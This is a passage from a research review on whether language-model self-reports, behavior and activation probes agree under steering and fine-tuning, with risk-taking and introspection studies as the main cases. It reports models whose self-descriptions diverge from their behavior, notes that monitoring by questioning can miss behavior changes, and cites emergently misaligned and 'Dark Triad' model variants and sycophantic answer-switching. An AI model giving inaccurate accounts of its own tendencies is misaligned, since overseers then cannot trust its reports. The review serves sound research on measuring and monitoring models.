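Kocielnik and colleagues read the probabilities of the possible answers instead of sampling one, so repeating a condition gives the same score. This makes a correlation across doses almost useless. If the self-report and behavior scores both change linearly with dose and without noise, their correlation r is 1 when both rise or both fall, and −1 when one rises and the other falls, however small the changes are. With only two doses, r is always 1 or −1 unless one of the scores doesn't change. Even a meaningless steering direction that moved both scores by a thousandth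 of a point would produce an r of 1 about half the time.

Noisier scores have a milder form of the same problem. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built a direction for each end of each Big Five trait. A second language model then rated how strongly the steered replies expressed the trait, from 0 to 100. The last column gives the correlation between these ratings and the dose.

| Direction | Dose −1 | Dose 0 | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | r with dose |
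|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 | 0.98 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 | 0.98 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 | 0.76 |

The outgoing direction raised the ratings by 74.5 points and the self-interested direction by only 16, but both correlations are 0.98. The dependable direction has a lower correlation because the model already seemed very dependable without steering and had little room to improve.

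Researchers therefore need to compare the size of an effect with a baseline. The standard baseline is a random direction of the same length at the same dose, which shows how much any change to the activations of that size moves the score. Kocielnik and colleagues used eight random directions for each model and counted an effect only if it went the intended way and lay more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average random swing. A test against zero would have been much too easy to pass, because they averaged each effect over 20 conditions and even a change of a fraction of a card would have been significant.

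Random directions can have large effects. *Don't Ask* compared the effects of probe directions and 20 random directions on ratings from 0 to 9 in two small models. In the smaller model, a random direction changed one rating by almost 4 points. The probe directions beat all 20 random directions in only four of the eight comparisons.

### Nine directions for one trait

Kocielnik and colleagues built nine risk-taking directions in each of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Ministral 3). Three directions came from descriptions of risk-takers, such as someone who bets large sums or craves new experiences. Two came from Big Five profiles that never mention risk. Two came from task instructions, one a command to flip as many cards as possible and the other a set of statements about intending to seek gains. The last two came from the model's own choices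 on different game boards.

They tested every direction on the card game, the balloon game, the DOSPERT risk questionnaire and the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI). They scored the BFI for the risk-taker's profile. The table gives the median swings, measured in standard deviations of the swings from random directions.

| Source of the direction | Directions | Self-report | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
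| Descriptions of risk-takers | 3 | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| Big Five profiles | 2 | 8.9 | 0.4 |
| Task instructions | 2 | 6.9 (BFI), 33.4 (DOSPERT) | 6.2 |
| The model's own choices | 2 | 1.8 | 42.1 |

The five directions from trait descriptions exceeded the control in 31 of 40 self-report combinations (direction, model and questionnaire) and in none of the 40 behavior combinations (direction, model and game). Directions from the model's own choices exceeded it in all 16 behavior combinations but barely changed self-report. Only the task instructions changed both, in 24 of 32 self-report and 11 of 16 behavior combinations.

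A correlation over doses would hide this pattern. Suppose a trait-description direction has the medians in the first row, an own-choice direction has those in the last row, and each is applied at doses of 1 and −1. The correlation between self-report and behavior is 1 for each direction separately, because all four medians are positive, but 0.28 over the four data points together. The trait-description direction has a correlation of 1 even though its effect on behavior is no larger than a random direction's.

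The trait directions may have been too weak to affect behavior. At a dose of 1, steering moved the scores less than the same text did as a prompt, by a median factor of 11. The researchers therefore raised the dose in steps to 8, but the average effect of the trait directions on behavior stayed between 0.0 and 1.3 standard deviations. A few combinations exceeded the control at higher doses, but not consistently. Three of the trait directions made Qwen more cautious in the card game. Weak steering may still partly explain the small effects on behavior, because even at a dose of 8 the thrill-seeking direction moved self-report only about a fifth as far as its text did as a prompt. But those prompts also changed self-report much more than behavior, as in the persona studies.

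Each direction moved the measure that most resembled its source. This is least surprising for the own-choice directions, since they were built from the games they were meant to influence. A direction from one game kept only 7% of its effect on the other game, so it is closer to a preference for turning many cards than to a general willingness to take risks. One of the Big Five profiles shares about as much wording with the BFI as a direction built from the BFI's own items. Shared wording can't fully explain the results, though, because the profiles moved DOSPERT scores about as far as BFI scores, and DOSPERT asks about activities such as betting at the horse races.

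The balloon game was poorly suited to these models because they assigned only about 4% of their probability to valid answers, compared with 98% in the card game.

### What the task instructions carried

The task instructions seemed to link self-report and behavior, so Kocielnik and colleagues checked what else the directions built from them captured. They built twelve more directions for surface features of the text, such as the wording of the task or the format of a rating scale. One contrasted instructions to turn over many cards with instructions to turn over few, without mentioning risk, gain or loss. It shifted behavior in the card game about one and a half times as much as the command to take maximum risks did.

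They then subtracted from each steering direction whatever it shared with the twelve surface directions. The task-instruction directions kept 32% of their effect on behavior (interval 18% to 47%), while the own-choice directions kept 74%. After the subtraction, the task-instruction directions did not affect behavior more than the control did at any dose up to 8, although they kept about two thirds of their effect on self-report. The apparent link between self-report and behavior therefore depended mostly on instructions about quantity.

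Steering with directions for large quantities also shifted scores on the personality questionnaire, about as much as steering with some of the risk directions did. This is a real example of steering directly affecting both methods.

The subtraction may remove too much, because taking more risk in the card game means naming a larger number. Kocielnik and colleagues accept that the quantity cues may be part of the intended policy. But twelve directions can't cover every surface feature, so some of the remaining 32% could come from wording. Either way, the result gives little reason to think that one internal direction for risk-taking controls both outputs.

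### Choosing the sign of the correlation

Kocielnik and colleagues also combined a direction that mainly changed self-report with one that mainly changed behavior. By varying the combination, they could make all four models report more risk-taking while taking either more risks or fewer.

An experimenter who steers with such combinations can therefore make the correlation positive or negative. That correlation would reflect the chosen combinations, not how self-report and behavior are related in the unsteered model. Disagreement between the two was harder to produce when the behavior direction also shifted self-report slightly the same way, which suggests some natural link. But the link was too weak to prevent disagreement in most cases.

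This suggests that monitoring a model by asking it questions can miss a change in its behavior. It isn't evidence that ordinary training or conversations often make a model's answers and behavior diverge.

### When the probe is also the steering direction

Adding a probe as a third method seems an obvious way to check whether steering changed the trait. The difficulty is that steering changes the probe's reading directly. If w is the list of probe weights and steering adds αv to the activation h, the new reading is

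$$w\cdot(h+\alpha v) = w\cdot h + \alpha\,(w\cdot v)$$

The last term follows from arithmetic alone. If the researcher probes and steers with the same direction, scaled to length 1, the probe reading rises by exactly the dose, α, whether or not anything else in the model changes. The correlation between the probe and the questionnaire across doses then mostly repeats the correlation between the dose and the questionnaire, so it adds almost no evidence.

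Applying the probe at a later layer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so the injected vector is still in the total that later layers receive. How much of it the probe picks up depends on the cosine between the injected vector and the probe's direction, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For most of their constructions, Kocielnik and colleagues found that the absolute cosine between a direction and its counterpart was about 0.5 two layers away and close to chance eight layers away. Researchers therefore have to calculate the cosine at the layer where they apply the probe.

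An independent probe would need to be built from different examples than the steering direction, preferably of a different kind. For example, a researcher who steers with trait descriptions could build the probe from the model's choices. The probe should have no component along the injected vector, or the researcher should subtract α(w·v) from every reading. Switching the steering off partway through a conversation and reading the probe on later text would be better still, because any change in the reading would then have to come through the model's own processing.

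The probe also needs some evidence of validity from unsteered text. *Don't Ask* tested this by telling models to reply in the happiest or saddest way possible, then removing the instruction and reading the probe on the new reply. It did the same for three other concepts, using eight models. In all 32 combinations of concept and model, the reading was higher for the reply that expressed more of the concept, and in 31 the difference was significant. The test used no steering or ratings, but it may show only that the probes detect the tone of a reply. The researchers acknowledge that their probes may measure something closer to expressed emotion than to an internal state.

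Sun and Zhang (2026) took a similar approach with altruism in *Persona Vectors in Games*. They prompted Qwen 2.5-7B to be altruistic or self-interested in six economic games and read its activations along an altruism direction. Altruistic prompts raised both the readings and another model's ratings of the replies. This involved no steering, so the arithmetic problem doesn't arise. But the direction came from similar prompts, so the two methods weren't fully independent.

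### Natural and steered differences in the same models

*Don't Ask* is especially useful because it measured natural and created variation in the same models. Eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters each had 100 ten-turn conversations with another language model playing the user. The topics ranged from sourdough baking to a rejected job application. At every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They asked in a copy of the conversation, so the questions didn't affect later turns.

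Steering along the matching probe direction changed the rating significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and concept. The rating changed in the opposite direction in two. From the negative to the positive dose, the average rating rose by 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the concept.

The natural differences between conversations gave a much less favorable result. Before the question, the probe was positively and significantly associated with the rating in only 13 of the 32 combinations, where it explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in ratings. At the start of the model's answer, the association was positive and significant in 19 combinations, where the probe explained an average of 13.6%. These averages cover different sets of combinations, but the contrast is similar across all 32, with 1.0% explained before the question and 8.4% at the start of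 the answer.

A researcher who had only steered the models would probably have concluded that the ratings reflect the probed state, whereas comparing conversations alone would have suggested that they hardly do. Both sets of results can be correct, because steering differed from an ordinary conversation in its timing and size.

The steering stayed on while the model read the question and began its answer. A natural state has to persist while the model reads the question, and the question changed the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, as did a question about the length of the previous reply. Readings at the start of two consecutive replies correlated at a median of 0.50, but readings at the start of a rating and the next ordinary reply correlated at only 0.12. Asking for a rating therefore removed most of the differences that the rating was meant to measure.

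The researchers tested the timing in LLaMA 3B by steering only part of the text. Steering the model's last reply, but not the question, moved the probe reading over that reply by 9 to 16 times its natural standard deviation, yet barely changed the self-reported rating. Steering the whole conversation before the question also had little effect on ratings, except those of focus, where it produced 29% of the full effect. Steering only from the question onward produced 68 to 104% of the full effect. The probe and the self-report disagreed almost completely in this test, although a study that steered throughout would have found that they agree.

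The size of the steering matters too. If a probe explains 2.0% of the variance in ratings, the correlation is about 0.14. Suppose a researcher steers half the data points up and half down, so that the two groups' readings are 10 natural standard deviations apart. That makes the spread of the readings about five times as wide. If the slope and the noise stay the same, the ratio of explained to unexplained variance rises by a factor of 25, from 0.0204 to 0.51, and the correlation becomes

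$$r = \sqrt{\frac{0.51}{1+0.51}} \approx 0.58$$

The increase from 0.14 to 0.58 comes entirely from the wider range, since each unit of the probe reading still corresponds to the same change in the rating.

The 13.6% is also not a reliable measure of the relation's true strength. At the start of the answer, the model's activations already contain information about the rating it is about to give, so the probe may partly be reading that rating, as the researchers acknowledge. However, the direction must be somewhat specific to the question, because the reading after a question about length predicted the emotional ratings much less well.

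### Scores that rise with the dose, and choices that don't

Several studies have found that trait scores change steadily with the steering dose within a moderate range. Feng and colleagues rewrote the 44 BFI items as scenarios and had another language model score the steered replies from 1 to 5. Between doses of −1 and 2, the correlation between dose and score exceeded 0.9 for most traits. Although the items come from a questionnaire, the scores are ratings of what the model wrote, so the result isn't evidence about self-report.

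Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, gave steered models a questionnaire covering eight styles of thinking and judging from Carl Jung's theory of personality. On one of these, extraverted feeling, Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.6 out of 100 without steering and between 39.7 and 92.4 with it. The unsteered score had far more room to fall than to rise, as with dependability in the study by Feng and colleagues.

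Agreement is less reliable when one of the measures is a decision. In one of Sun and Zhang's games, the model could give away any part of $100. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 at an altruism dose of 3, and its words and choices moved together. But in a game about making amends for an earlier loss, ratings of its altruism tripled between doses of 0 and 5, while the amount it offered rose by only half.

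As steering along a forgiveness direction grew stronger, another language model judged the replies to be more forgiving, but in several games the choices became less forgiving. In the trust game, the strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and proposed sending a small sum, around $30, as a measured first step. Without steering, it tended to sympathize with the other player's difficulties and point to the possible gains. A probe reading along the forgiveness direction would necessarily have risen with the steering strength, so it would have agreed with the judge's ratings even as the choices in those games became less forgiving.

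Sending a little at a time reflects a different trait from the one the payments were meant to measure, though it is arguably a sensible form of forgiveness. Averaging the ratings and payments into a single forgiveness score would hide the disagreement between them.

### Too much steering

At high doses, steering may stop the model from functioning normally. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including personality traits, writing habits and imitations of famous people. As the dose rose from 1 to 20, expression of the target behavior typically increased and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Relevance averaged 44.0 out of 100 across all steered replies, compared with about 80 for prompting.

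With a curve like this, the correlation can take almost any value, depending on which doses are included. For example, a questionnaire might give scores of 3, 5, 6, 5 and 3 at five increasing doses, while the number of cards is 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16. These invented scores correlate at 0.98 over the first three doses, −0.98 over the last three, and exactly 0 over all five. If both measures collapse at about the same dose, the breakdown can also produce a positive correlation unrelated to the trait.

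Researchers find the limit in different ways. Zai and colleagues discarded any condition in which the model completed fewer than 80% of the questionnaire tasks. Sun and Zhang mostly kept to doses between −3 and 3, because at higher doses the model's stated reasons sometimes contradicted its choice and it occasionally switched between English and Chinese. Kocielnik and colleagues recorded how much probability the model gave to valid answers and how often scores were at the edge of the scale. At a dose of 8, half of the choices under own-choice steering were within two cards or pumps of the minimum or maximum, which left little room to measure any further effect.

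The random-direction control must also be run at the same dose as the trait direction. At a dose of 8, random directions disturbed the questionnaires 5 to 9 times as much as at a dose of 1, and the games 2 to 7 times as much. A study that compares a trait direction at a high dose with random directions at a low dose will count general disruption as an effect of the trait.

### Directions that overlap

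Steering one trait can also change others. Feng and colleagues describe their Big Five directions as approximately orthogonal, but the directions for nervousness and carelessness were positively related. Zai and colleagues cite work by Bhandari and colleagues, which found that Big Five steering directions were geometrically dependent and that even geometric independence didn't guarantee independent effects on behavior.

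Kocielnik and colleagues took the directions derived from risk descriptions and removed everything they shared with the other directions that moved self-report, which came from Big Five profiles and task instructions. The risk directions then kept only 7% of their effect on self-report. A strong effect on a risk questionnaire therefore doesn't show that a direction is specific to risk.

Directions at right angles can also depend on the same later processing. Removing the twelve surface directions from the model's activations, instead of from the steering direction, almost eliminated the effect on self-report, while removing twelve random directions left it intact. Removing the surface directions also changed the unsteered answers, so they may be necessary for producing any rating. A small cosine between two directions therefore shows that they differ where the researcher measures them, but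 not that the model uses them independently.

### Doses are not a population

Steering strengths have no natural population to sample from, so a researcher who picks their range also picks the trait variance. Zai and colleagues searched for the layer and strengths that gave the widest range of scores, which is sensible for showing that steering works. The same search gave a range for extraverted feeling of 52.6 points in Llama but only 19.9 in Qwen.

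Models also respond differently to nominally equal doses. In Kocielnik and colleagues' card game, the spread of swings across steering methods was ten times as large for Qwen as for Ministral, even with doses scaled to each model's activations. If a researcher pooled the raw scores into one correlation, Qwen would dominate it. Dividing by the swings from random directions reduced the largest difference between models in that game from 9.8-fold to 1.9-fold. On DOSPERT, it slightly increased the differences, so it isn't a general solution.

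Testing more doses of one direction shows the shape of the response in more detail, but it doesn't show whether another direction for the same trait would have the same effect. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore treated all results from one direction in one model as related when they calculated their uncertainty. A study can report how far each score moves per unit of dose, how far random directions move it, and the dose at which replies begin to break down. It can also express doses in natural standard deviations, so readers can tell whether the model would ever reach such a state without steering.

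## Studies that fine-tune variants of one model

A researcher who fine-tunes a model knows what the training data were meant to teach, which outsiders rarely know about a released model. For example, a researcher could train five copies of a model on choices between gambles, with the riskier gamble as the right answer in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the examples. They could then measure each copy's risk-taking in three ways: how often it chooses the riskier option in new gambles, how it rates its own risk-taking, and what a probe of its activations indicates. When ratings and behavior disagree in a released model, either measurement could be wrong. With the fine-tuned copies, the researcher can compare both measurements with what each copy was trained to do. If the behavior matches the training and the ratings don't, the training worked and the ratings are probably wrong.

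### Random preferences as a standard

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used a more detailed target than the level of one trait. They set up 100 characters who each make one kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing between condos or Thor choosing between refrigerators. The options differ on five attributes, and each character has five weights, drawn at random between −100 and 100, for how much it values them. With x₁ to x₅ for an option's rescaled attributes and ω₁ to ω₅ for the weights, the character prefers the option with the higher value of

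$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i x_i$$

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. The 5,000 examples never mentioned the weights. All 100 characters were prompts within one trained copy of each model ("Imagine you are Macbeth"), not separate models. The scoring had four steps:

1. Offer the trained model 50 new choices for each character, each in its own conversation.
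2. Use logistic regression to estimate, from these choices, the weights the model actually applied. These are the enacted weights.
3. In other conversations, ask the model how heavily it weighs each attribute, and average ten answers to get the reported weights.
4. Correlate the weights over all the attributes of all the characters, which gives up to 500 data points.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
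|---|---|---|
| Target and enacted weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported and enacted weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Untrained model's reports and trained model's enacted weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The first row confirms that the training worked, and the second shows that the self-reports were moderately accurate. Common sense can't explain this accuracy, because the weights were random and a character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The untrained models had the same common sense, and their reports were almost unrelated to the enacted weights.

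The name Macbeth only selects preferences that the model learned in training, whereas the prompts in the persona studies specify what the model should report or how it should act.

However, each data point is one attribute of one character, so the correlation doesn't show whether self-reports would rank several models correctly. If one variant exaggerated all its weights and another understated them, both could still have a high correlation, but comparing their reports on any one attribute would be misleading.

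### Accurate choices come before accurate reports

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they trained one adapter, a small set of added parameters that leaves the original ones unchanged, and it again held all 100 characters. For each character, they correlated the weights across the five attributes, then averaged the correlations over characters. Their "decision performance" is the correlation between target and enacted weights, and "faithfulness" is the correlation between enacted and reported weights.

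Models of every size reached a decision performance of about 0.9. Before training, all but the smallest were more faithful than chance, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. Training replaced these common-sense preferences with random ones, and only the 32B model began to recover its earlier faithfulness. The 4B and 8B models ended with negative faithfulness, which Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain.

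In a 32B model with better training settings, faithfulness rose from about 0.25 to 0.83 between checkpoints 1000 and 3000, long after the model's choices had become accurate. Decision performance rose only from 0.82 to 0.92 over the same period. A researcher who had stopped at checkpoint 1000 would have concluded that the model could hardly describe its preferences. So a low correlation after brief training is weak evidence against self-report, even when the behavior has already changed as intended.

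Faithfulness depended on which layers were trained as well as on model size. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 14B model's 40 layers gave much more faithful reports than training all of them, while training only later layers gave faithfulness near or below zero. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the model can describe its preferences only if training stores them early enough in the network for its existing description mechanisms to use them. In a test of two Gemma 4 models, some runs of the 31B model combined accurate choices with a faithfulness of at least 0.8. In all the other runs with accurate choices, faithfulness was 0.3 or lower. One training run may therefore be a poor guide to what a model can report.

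The study also includes some variants that are separate subjects. For each of 32 new characters, the researchers trained one small adapter on top of the early checkpoint and another on top of the late one. They estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to making choices and to reporting weights, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two patterns. The similarity averaged 0.34 in the faithful variants and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones, so this internal measure can separate the two groups without anyone reading the reports.

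The researchers used an extreme-groups design, keeping only pairs with faithfulness below 0.3 on the early checkpoint and above 0.9 on the late one. Every faithful variant was also built on the late checkpoint, which could differ from the early one in other ways. Without the selection, the difference in similarity was still 0.21. Among the 100 characters in the early checkpoint, where differences between checkpoints can't affect the result, similarity and faithfulness correlated at only 0.20 (interval 0.01 to 0.38). Noise probably explains part of the drop, since each character's faithfulness comes from five attributes.

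### Models trained on risky choices

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, had earlier fine-tuned models toward a single trait. They trained each model to consistently choose either the risky or the safe option in many scenarios, without labeling either option as risky. Models trained on the risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking, even with no examples of those choices in the conversation.

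Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated this with Gemma 2 9B. Their questions included "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", to be answered in one word, and a request to rate its attitude to risk from 0 to 100. All of the trained model's answers counted as accurate, even when the adapter was as simple as possible and changed only one layer. This doesn't show whether the ratings would also reflect smaller differences, such as between 60% and 90% risky training examples. The first question also resembles the training, because it is a choice between a risky and a safe option.

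In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined what training on risky or safe choices changes in Gemma 3 12B. The adapter added almost the same vector, apart from its length and sign, whether the model was reading a training example or a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Training a single vector directly also made the model describe itself as risky or safe. Training on choices can therefore work much like steering, with one internal change affecting both choices and self-descriptions.

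This seems to conflict with the steering experiments of Kocielnik and colleagues, in which directions taken from a model's own choices strongly affected its behavior but barely affected its self-reports. Those directions came from a single game and may have captured little more than a preference for turning many cards. Training over varied scenarios favors a vector that represents risk more generally. But such a vector may also make certain words more likely, and many of the words most strongly associated with the safe-choice vector concerned caution or reduction. If the vector makes the model say "cautious" directly rather than by changing its preferences, this effect accounts for some of the agreement between self-reports and behavior.

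### Does self-knowledge extend to other areas?

If fine-tuning gave a model a general ability to describe itself, the internal changes behind different self-descriptions should be related. Bozoukov and colleagues compared training on risky choices with training on insecure computer code in one larger model. The vectors from the two kinds of training pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with cosines between −0.27 and 0.19. When they applied the vectors from one kind of training to questions about the other, only 10 to 22% of the answers were accurate.

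Training on accurate self-descriptions generalizes further, at least within one kind of task. Plunkett and colleagues trained their fine-tuned models to report the correct weights for half of the characters, then tested them on the other half. The correlation between reported and enacted weights rose to 0.74 in GPT-4o and 0.75 in GPT-4o mini. For 100 new characters whose preferences had not been set by fine-tuning, it rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini.

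The results for the new characters are harder to interpret because common sense can again help a model report the weights behind its choices. A model may use the assumption that Jean Valjean would want cheap cereal both to choose cereal for him and to report that price matters to him. Another model could use the same assumption to report those weights just as well. To show self-knowledge, a study would need to compare the model's reports with another model's reports about the same choices.

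Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made this comparison for nine behavioral evaluations. They asked each model how often it would show a certain behavior in different situations, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected. They computed the correlations across situations within each model, then averaged them over models and evaluations.

| Prediction of a model's behavior | r |
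|---|---|
| Its own prediction, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own prediction, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction for "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |

Asking a model about itself gave no advantage over asking it about AI agents in general. An accurate self-report can therefore reflect knowledge that any capable model has, which is why random training targets are useful.

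Blandfort and Pawar then fine-tuned four models on records of their own answers to yes-or-no questions. They tested whether each model could predict its bias toward agreeing, measured by how much more often it endorses a behavior when the endorsing answer is "yes" than when it is "no". On topics left out of training, the correlation between the model's predictions and its behavior rose from 0.76 to 0.95 for Gemma 4 31B and from −0.17 to about 0.7 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

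But the training also changed the bias that the models were learning to predict, so a model's predictions might fit its old behavior better or worse than its new behavior. The correlations of predictions with old and new behavior differed by 0.20 in Llama 3.3 70B, whose behavior changed most, by 0.10 in Qwen2.5 72B, and by less than 0.01 in the other two models, whose behavior changed little. A researcher therefore has to measure behavior again after any training on self-descriptions.

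The improvement hardly extended to the other evaluations. Gains were inconsistent across models, and there were none in most evaluations. In an evaluation of demographic bias, the correlation for Gemma's self-reports rose by 0.41, but the average behavior of other models, which doesn't depend on Gemma's self-reports, also became a better predictor of Gemma's behavior, by 0.12. Training had made Gemma more typical, which may explain part of the improvement in its self-reports.

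*Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict features of their next reply, such as the second word, predict their own behavior better than other models trained on the same data can predict it. When Blandfort and Pawar gave Llama similar training, its accuracy rose from 46 to 74%, but the average correlation between its self-reports and its behavior across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. The difference between the two measures was even sharper here. They suggest this is because the activations that produce a reply contain information about that reply, but no one set of activations contains information about a tendency over many situations.

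### Fine-tuned models that people made for other purposes

Most of these studies implanted a chosen behavior and then asked the model about it. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) instead collected 213 public variants of Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B, many of them unrelated to safety. They had a language model judge how far each variant complied with harmful requests in 13 categories, then asked the variant whether it had become safer, become riskier or stayed about the same in each category.

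For variants held back for testing, the variants' own answers were correct 13% of the time for Qwen and 29% for Gemma, below the 33% expected from random guessing. Noise alone would bring accuracy close to 33%, which means many answers must have leaned toward a wrong label.

The researchers also trained adapters to help the variants describe their own changes. In familiar categories, the best adapter raised accuracy to 73% for Qwen and 61% for Gemma, compared with 65% and 54% for always giving the most common label from training. When both the variants and the categories were new, the adapter scored 56% and 52%, compared with 48% and 51% for the constant answer. A probe trained on the same activations did slightly worse than the constant answer on these new cases. The adapters helped the variants describe their own changes, but little of this ability carried over to new categories.

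Public variants have the advantage that nobody created their differences for the study, but a sample of them can contain near copies from the same developer. Yoshida and colleagues therefore put all variants from each account on the same side of the train-test split. A cross-method correlation over public variants would need a similar precaution.

An adapter trained on other behaviors can fail to report a behavior correctly, even one that was deliberately implanted. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested an earlier adapter on seven hidden behaviors. The share of correct reports ranged from zero to 100%, and where it was near zero, more than 95% of the reports described a wrong behavior. Their own adapter worked to some degree for all seven. But its training moves the model's activations toward a direction that represents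 the behavior, so its reports wouldn't be independent of a probe that used the same direction.

### Probe readings across variants

Probes are easier to compare across variants than across unrelated models, because copies of one model have the same layers and activations. A researcher can build one probe in the original model and apply it to every copy. *Personality Vector* (2025) gives some evidence that this is reasonable. When Llama 3.1 8B answered a personality questionnaire, its activations were similar (cosine similarity above 0.90) whether a prompt or fine-tuning had given it the personality. Some of this similarity probably comes from the questionnaire text, which was the same in both cases.

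Such comparisons often use persona vectors as probes, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used their procedure for writing prompts to build directions for 240 traits. A language model writes pairs of system prompts that encourage or discourage a trait, and a judge scores the replies from 0 to 100. Because the direction comes from these prompts, it doesn't share source material with a variant's fine-tuning data.

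*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) used a persona vector for "evil" to study Qwen2.5 14B after fine-tuning on health advice. The further the training data moved the activations along this vector, the more strongly the model expressed the trait afterward. But some of the data showed an evil character while the rest only gave incorrect advice, and the evil-character data produced both larger shifts and stronger expression. This difference could account for much of the relation. The evidence would be more convincing if larger shifts also predicted stronger expression within each kind of data.

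Varying a trait with prompts raises the same problem. *Neural Transparency* (2025) compared persona scores with five levels of trait expression, using five system prompts for each level. The scores rose linearly with the level for most traits, though only weakly for hallucination. This comparison relates the scores to the level each prompt was meant to produce, so a further test would be needed to relate them to the model's behavior.

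A high correlation between probe and behavior over such prompts could come entirely from differences between levels, as with the pooled ADHD personas, so a study should also report the correlation within each level. If the within-level correlation were near zero, the probe could distinguish prompts that encourage a trait from prompts that discourage it, but it couldn't detect smaller differences between prompts at the same level.

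### Training that changes more than the trait

Fine-tuning a model on one trait usually changes others too. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), variants trained toward Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy also differed in empathy and moral decisions. Differences between models accounted for 68% of the variance in Machiavellianism and 33% of the variance in the ability to understand others' feelings.

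In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects for 24 traits in three models, using prompts and training to raise one trait at a time. On average, the other traits changed about a quarter as much as the target trait. Some side effects were surprising. For example, training on cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

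Side effects of fine-tuning can create correlations between measures of different traits. Suppose a researcher trains variants at strengths 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each step raises self-reported risk-taking by 1 and compliance with harmful requests by 0.27. If both measures have unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, they correlate at 0.57. Doubling the strengths raises the correlation to 0.82. Strong training can therefore raise a questionnaire's correlation with behaviors it isn't meant to predict as well as those it is, so a study should train variants only as far as ordinary models might plausibly differ.

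Fine-tuning also causes some changes regardless of the trait it is meant to teach. Hunter and colleagues found that the average effect of training on other traits predicted a new variant's side effects fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.58). In Qwen3.5 9B, this drift moved the model back toward its base version. Comparing trained variants with the original model could therefore create a correlation unrelated to the target trait. The researchers also trained copies on data meant to teach no particular trait, and these copies provide a better baseline.

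Side effects also vary with the training method. Those from training on example replies correlated at only 0.42 with those from reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for expressing a trait. If a questionnaire and a behavioral measure agree under both methods, a shared side effect is a less likely explanation.

Successive versions of one model aren't independent, which raises a further problem. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which can make a model harmful in many unrelated situations. They then trained the same variants on correct answers or secure code to reverse the change. Across 15 versions, self-assessed and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79.

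These versions came from only three original models, and each corrected version continued from a harmful one. The correlation also pools stages that differ greatly in both measures, and it hides a disagreement between the measures at particular stages. On scales from 0 to 1, the corrected trivia models averaged 0.43 for measured harmfulness, slightly above the uncorrected code models at 0.39. But their self-rated harmfulness averaged only 0.14, compared with 0.36 for the code models. Correcting the trivia models improved their self-descriptions more than their behavior.

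### Training on behavior and training on self-descriptions

Training examples may teach self-descriptions even when the researcher wants to teach only behavior. If a model is trained to reply, "I'll take the gamble, because I enjoy risk", it learns how to answer the questionnaire as well as which option to choose. In the score equation, this is a direct effect of training on self-report. Plunkett's team largely avoided this effect in their first experiment by training the models to answer only A or B.

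Even when the examples contain no self-descriptions, training on choices might separately create a tendency to report the matching weights, as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge. Atkinson and colleagues found some evidence against this for the faithful variants. They kept only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task (choosing or reporting), switched off the rest, and tested it on the other task. Faithful variants needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This suggests that the faithful variants' choices and reports drew on some of the same learned information.

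If a researcher trains a model on self-descriptions that give the right weights for Macbeth, a correct report about Macbeth is no evidence of validity, because the researcher supplied the answer. Correct reports about other characters, as in Plunkett's second experiment, are evidence that the model's self-reports after this training are valid for that kind of preference. They don't validate the self-reports the model gave before the training, or those of a model that never had it.

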